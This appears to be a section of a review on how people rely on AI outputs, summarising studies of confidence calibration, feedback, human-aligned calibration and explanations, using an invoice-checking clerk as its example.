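A reviewer relies on a model appropriately if she accepts its correct outputs and rejects its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting a correct one is under-reliance. Liking or trusting a model is different from relying on it appropriately. Raees and Papangelis point out that people can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

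In 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed, participants answered a question themselves, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The most informative cases are those where either the participant's first answer or the AI's answer was right, but not both.

| Person's first answer | AI's answer | Person's final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
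| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect reliance on the AI |

Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in the first two rows that end with the right answer. Relative self-reliance is the same share for the last two rows. Suppose the clerk misreads 30 totals that the model gets right, and correctly reads 10 that the model gets wrong. If she switches to the model's answer in 24 of the 30 cases and in 4 of the 10, her relative AI reliance is .80 and her relative self-reliance is .60. She ends with 20 more correct totals than she had before seeing the model's answers. Copying the model every time would also have gained 20 (30 corrected, 10 spoiled), but her relative self-reliance would have been 0. Final accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether she caught any of the model's errors.

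Asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's advice may itself change their behaviour. Raees and Papangelis list requiring this kind of effort among the few measures that improved reliance, so people may use AI advice less carefully in ordinary work than in these experiments.

### Learning to read a distorted score

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn what a misleading confidence score means. Each of 200 participants watched 50 one-second animations of coloured dots. After each animation, they saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence, and judged whether the AI was correct. They immediately learned whether their judgement was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots and the AI was right half the time, so the confidence was the only useful clue.

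Li and Steyvers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of confidence signal. Each accuracy below is the share of judgements about the AI that were right.

| Confidence signal | When to judge the AI correct | Accuracy, trials 1–10 | Accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Above .50 | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Above about .75 | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Above about .25 | 62% | 88% |
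| Reversed (high confidence meant likely error) | Below .50 | 42% | 69% |

With the overconfident AI, participants at first accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the end, they accepted 19% of the wrong answers and 92% of the right ones. The reversed signal was much harder for participants. In that group, 44% failed to exceed 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

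To explain the learning, Li and Steyvers assumed that people convert the displayed confidence $c$ into a perceived chance $v$ that the AI is right, using the same kind of curve as Platt scaling:

$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is baseline trust and $w$ is sensitivity to the confidence. After each trial, both change in proportion to the gap between the outcome (1 or 0) and $v$. According to the fitted values, a typical participant with the overconfident AI first read a confidence of .60 as a chance of about .70, and .80 as about .80. By trial 50, the participant read them as about .32 and .88. The true chances were about .01 and .95, so participants had learned which way to correct the score but still didn't correct it enough.

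With the reversed signal, both successful and unsuccessful learners started out expecting high confidence to mean a right answer. The successful learners ended with a negative $w$, meaning they took high confidence as a warning that the answer was wrong. The others ended with a $w$ near zero, so they had stopped trusting the confidence but had not learned to read it in reverse.

The confidence scores behind these results separated correct answers from wrong ones unusually well. Before rounding, a randomly chosen correct answer from the standard AI had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 99.8% of the time. Raw confidence signals on document fields separate right values from wrong ones much less well, so a clerk would see many more exceptions and would probably learn more slowly.

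### Reviewers without feedback

Participants needed feedback to learn which of the four signals they had, because nothing else on the screen showed whether the AI was right. No group received delayed or partial feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how much feedback people need or how soon they need it. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is delayed or partial.

Many reviewers find out late, or never, whether their decisions were right. If a clerk approves a wrong total, she may hear about it months later from a supplier, or not at all. In some jobs, the decision determines whether anyone learns the outcome. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) gives the example of a bank, which learns whether a customer would default only if it grants the loan. A loan officer who rejects every application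 with a low score will never discover whether those scores are too pessimistic. Random audits can supply some of the missing answers, but the clerk can learn from them only if someone tells her the results.

People can also lose an independent sense of their own reliability, and a reviewer whose confidence only copies the model's adds little as a second check. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that participants' confidence in themselves moved towards the AI's displayed confidence, and that this effect could persist after the AI was gone. Immediate feedback reduced the effect.

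### Does calibration change decisions?

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) compared calibrated and uncalibrated probabilities in two experiments. In one, 150 people each saw 20 rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people played loan officers and rated how likely they would be to approve each of 20 loans, before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Both groups then saw the real outcomes and rated their trust in the model.

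Each participant saw one of five versions of the predictions. Calibration lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from .089 to .008 for rain and from .064 to .006 for loans, but it barely changed how closely people's actions followed the predictions. Trust ratings also didn't differ significantly, except that people gave lower ratings to a version with random outcomes.

Another version adjusted the calibrated probabilities using prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge risk. According to this theory, people treat a displayed probability $p$ as if it were

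$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}$$

Nizri and colleagues used a $\gamma$ of .71, which means that a probability of .90 feels like about .79 and one of .10 feels like about .17. Their software compensated by making probabilities more extreme, displaying a true .80 as about .94. Adjusting calibrated probabilities in this way produced the highest correlation between predictions and actions in both experiments, although for loans the correlation was not significantly higher than with adjusted uncalibrated probabilities.

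The correlation measures how closely people followed the model, including when it was wrong, so a higher value doesn't show that they made better decisions. It is also not very sensitive to calibration. Isotonic regression, the calibration method used here, keeps probabilities in nearly the same order, so people who cancelled more readily at higher probabilities could produce a similar correlation whether or not the probabilities were calibrated.

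### Probabilities, explanations and evidence

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares several displays in studies of university students. In one study, 100 students solved ten visual puzzles each, either alone or with one of four kinds of AI help. In another, 80 students answered ten questions from the LSAT, a law-school admission test, always with AI help. The researchers chose questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten.

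| Task and display | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Gave the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, answer with language model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, answer with probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, answer with language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
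| LSAT, answer with expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, answer with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who solved the puzzles alone were right only 24.6% of the time, so seeing the AI's answer helped a lot. Accuracy on the puzzles did not differ significantly among the displays with AI help. On the LSAT questions, showing the language model's explanations clearly gave the highest accuracy, while showing probabilities did no better than showing the answer alone. One likely reason is that the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues also suggest that a written argument is easier to check against a written question than against a visual pattern. The two tasks used different models, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the task.

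Explanations can also raise confidence without improving answers. In a smaller study, 27 students answered visual puzzles before seeing the AI's answer, after seeing it, and again after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, hardly changed after the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

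In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 participants source material as well as a certainty score. Each participant saw eight factual claims, each with an AI's verdict, a certainty percentage and two evidence documents they could open. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

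| AI's verdict | Share of verdicts that people used |
|---|---|
| Correct | 73.4% |
| Incorrect | 35.7% |
| High certainty | 62.6% |
| Low certainty | 46.5% |

The researchers had selected claims so that certainty was unrelated to correctness. The 16-point effect of certainty therefore couldn't help people separate right verdicts from wrong ones. To do that, they must have used the evidence, the explanations or their own knowledge. Participants said they used the evidence in 67.8% of decisions and the certainty in 31.0%.

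The type of explanation made no significant difference to which verdicts people used, but it did affect how much they read. Of the people who had no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations. Every group could open the evidence, so the study doesn't show how much worse people would have done without the evidence. Choosing more research also had no downside for participants, as it would for a clerk with a long queue.

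### Choosing among AI partners

Experienced players also gave confidence little weight in a trivia tournament. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed 23 expert players in nine teams over 24 games. The teams chose partners from 16 AI agents. On some questions, an agent could answer by itself unless the team had muted it. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting agents, but 73% of the 387 muting decisions came later than was optimal.

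On other questions, the team gave an answer, saw two agents' answers with confidences and explanations, then gave a final answer. Over 1,440 such decisions, accuracy rose from 42.8% to 81.7%. Someone who knew the right answer and always picked the better of the two agents' answers would have scored 77.6%.

One of the researchers watched recordings to determine why teams revised their answers. Agreement with or between the agents accounted for 54.8% of these decisions, the players' own knowledge for 35.0%, explanations for 4.4% and confidence for 2.2%. When teams relied on confidence, they were right 52.3% of the time, though this figure comes from a few dozen decisions at most.

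The agents had different builders, and their confidence scores had no common scale. On a question about the element midway between boron and fluorine, one agent answered carbon with 93% confidence and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. When agents disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time early in the tournament and 75.0% later. A label such as "more reliable on music questions" might have helped them sooner than a confidence score for each answer.

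Agreement was a stronger signal, but it could also mislead teams. If one agent repeated a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other agent's right answer 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues report that following agreement was always correct. That can't be accurate, since they also describe teams giving up right answers because both agents agreed on a wrong one.

### Alignment with the reviewer's confidence

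A reviewer combines the model's confidence in an output with her own. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) argues that even a calibrated score can prevent good decisions if the two are not aligned. They are aligned if an increase in one or both never comes with a lower chance that the output is right.

Suppose the clerk glances at each scan and feels unsure or fairly sure that the model's total is right. She then sees the model's confidence, which is .60 or .80. The four combinations are equally common, and the table shows how often the total is right for each.

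| Model's confidence | Clerk unsure | Clerk fairly sure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| .60 | .90 | .30 | .60 |
| .80 | .90 | .70 | .80 |

The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is not aligned with the clerk's. This could happen if she feels surest about neatly printed foreign invoices, on which the model often misreads decimal commas. If she should accept only totals with at least an .80 chance of being right, the best rule is to accept those she is unsure about and check the rest, which she is unlikely to do unless told. If she instead accepts only the totals on which both she and the model are more confident, 30% of the totals she accepts will be wrong.

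Calibrating the model separately for each level of the clerk's confidence solves the problem. The software would show .90 for every total she is unsure about, and .30 or .70 for the others. She could then accept every total shown at .80 or higher. This method, a form of multicalibration, requires the clerk to record her own confidence first. It also requires enough checked totals at each level.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested the idea with 703 people playing a card game. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's confidence that the card was red and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated in three groups, but the researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards the players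 saw.

When their first guess was not the best one, players in the two better-aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to switch to the best guess than players in the worst-aligned group. But the groups also had different information, so alignment may not explain the whole difference. A fourth group saw the same selection of cards as the worst-aligned group, but with the AI's confidence adjusted by multicalibration. In this fairer comparison, the gain was only about 2 points. The adjustment removed less than half of the largest alignment error, so a better adjustment might help more.

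Alignment could also make a score easier to learn to use. With four levels of human confidence and 13 of AI confidence, a person might have to learn the right decision for 52 combinations. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that under perfect alignment, the best policy needs only one cut-off on the AI's confidence for each level of the person's confidence, so four in all. Learning algorithms that used this structure made fewer serious mistakes on most of the data tested, but the study did not test whether people also learn faster.

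### Deliberately overconfident scores

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) found that exaggerating a score can improve decisions. The study used four tasks: dating paintings, identifying cities, spotting sarcasm and guessing incomes. Participants answered, saw the AI's advice and could then revise their answer. In earlier data, people changed their response only about half the time. The researchers used those data to model how people react to advice, then chose a curve that raised the displayed confidence without changing the recommended answer.

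Each task had 50 American participants, randomly assigned to see either the original or the raised confidence. Raised confidence improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. Among new participants in Britain, accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for cities with the raised confidence than with the original.

The advice was right 78% to 90% of the time and people alone were right 64% to 73% of the time, so following the advice more often, for any reason, would usually help. In simulations, the gain fell from 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate to 0.7 points when it was 75% accurate. Participants got no feedback on individual questions, so they had little chance to notice the exaggeration. Li and Steyvers' participants, who got feedback, learned to discount an overconfident AI within 50 trials.

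Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use. This objection seems decisive for review work, because a reviewer's job is to find wrong outputs and the display is designed to make her follow the model more often. Any expected loss calculated from the displayed number would also be wrong. Nizri and colleagues' correction would cause the same error, even though it aims to make people perceive the true probability.

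If the model is so much better than the clerk on some outputs that she should nearly always agree with it, the department can accept those outputs automatically and audit a sample. It doesn't need to exaggerate the confidence it shows her to get her approval.

### A number, a flag or a reason

A numeric score is most useful to reviewers who regularly learn the outcomes and see all scores on the same scale. The department should calibrate it on the kind of documents the clerk handles, because models' stated confidence varies so much between tasks. Even then, the score may not be enough alone. Raees and Papangelis include showing the AI's uncertainty among the measures that have no clear effect on whether people rely on AI appropriately, though they base this on one study.

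A clerk who sees a flag such as "check this total" doesn't have to interpret a probability, because the software has already applied the threshold. Cohen and colleagues' puzzle data give some indirect support for this approach. If software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and otherwise kept the student's answer, accuracy would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5%. They calculated this afterwards from existing answers and didn't test such a system with people. Flags might also lead reviewers to ignore unflagged outputs.

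A reason helps most when the reviewer can check it quickly. In the trivia tournament, teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when the explanation cited specific clues from the question. But players also tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or repeated words from the question, although coherent reasoning was a better sign of a right answer. For an invoice, the software could highlight where it found the total on the scan and show a specific reason for doubt, such as "the subtotal and tax do not add up to this amount". The clerk can check both faster than she can judge a general argument for why the model is right.

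When an amount is large enough to justify the time, the clerk could type the total from the scan before seeing the model's answer. Her entry would then be independent of the model's, and she could recheck any total where the two differ. None of these experiments compared a number, a flag and a highlighted source on the same invoices. A department could run this comparison by adding totals with known errors to the queue, varying the display and counting how many errors the clerks accept. Telling the clerks their results afterwards would also give them feedback that routine review lacks.
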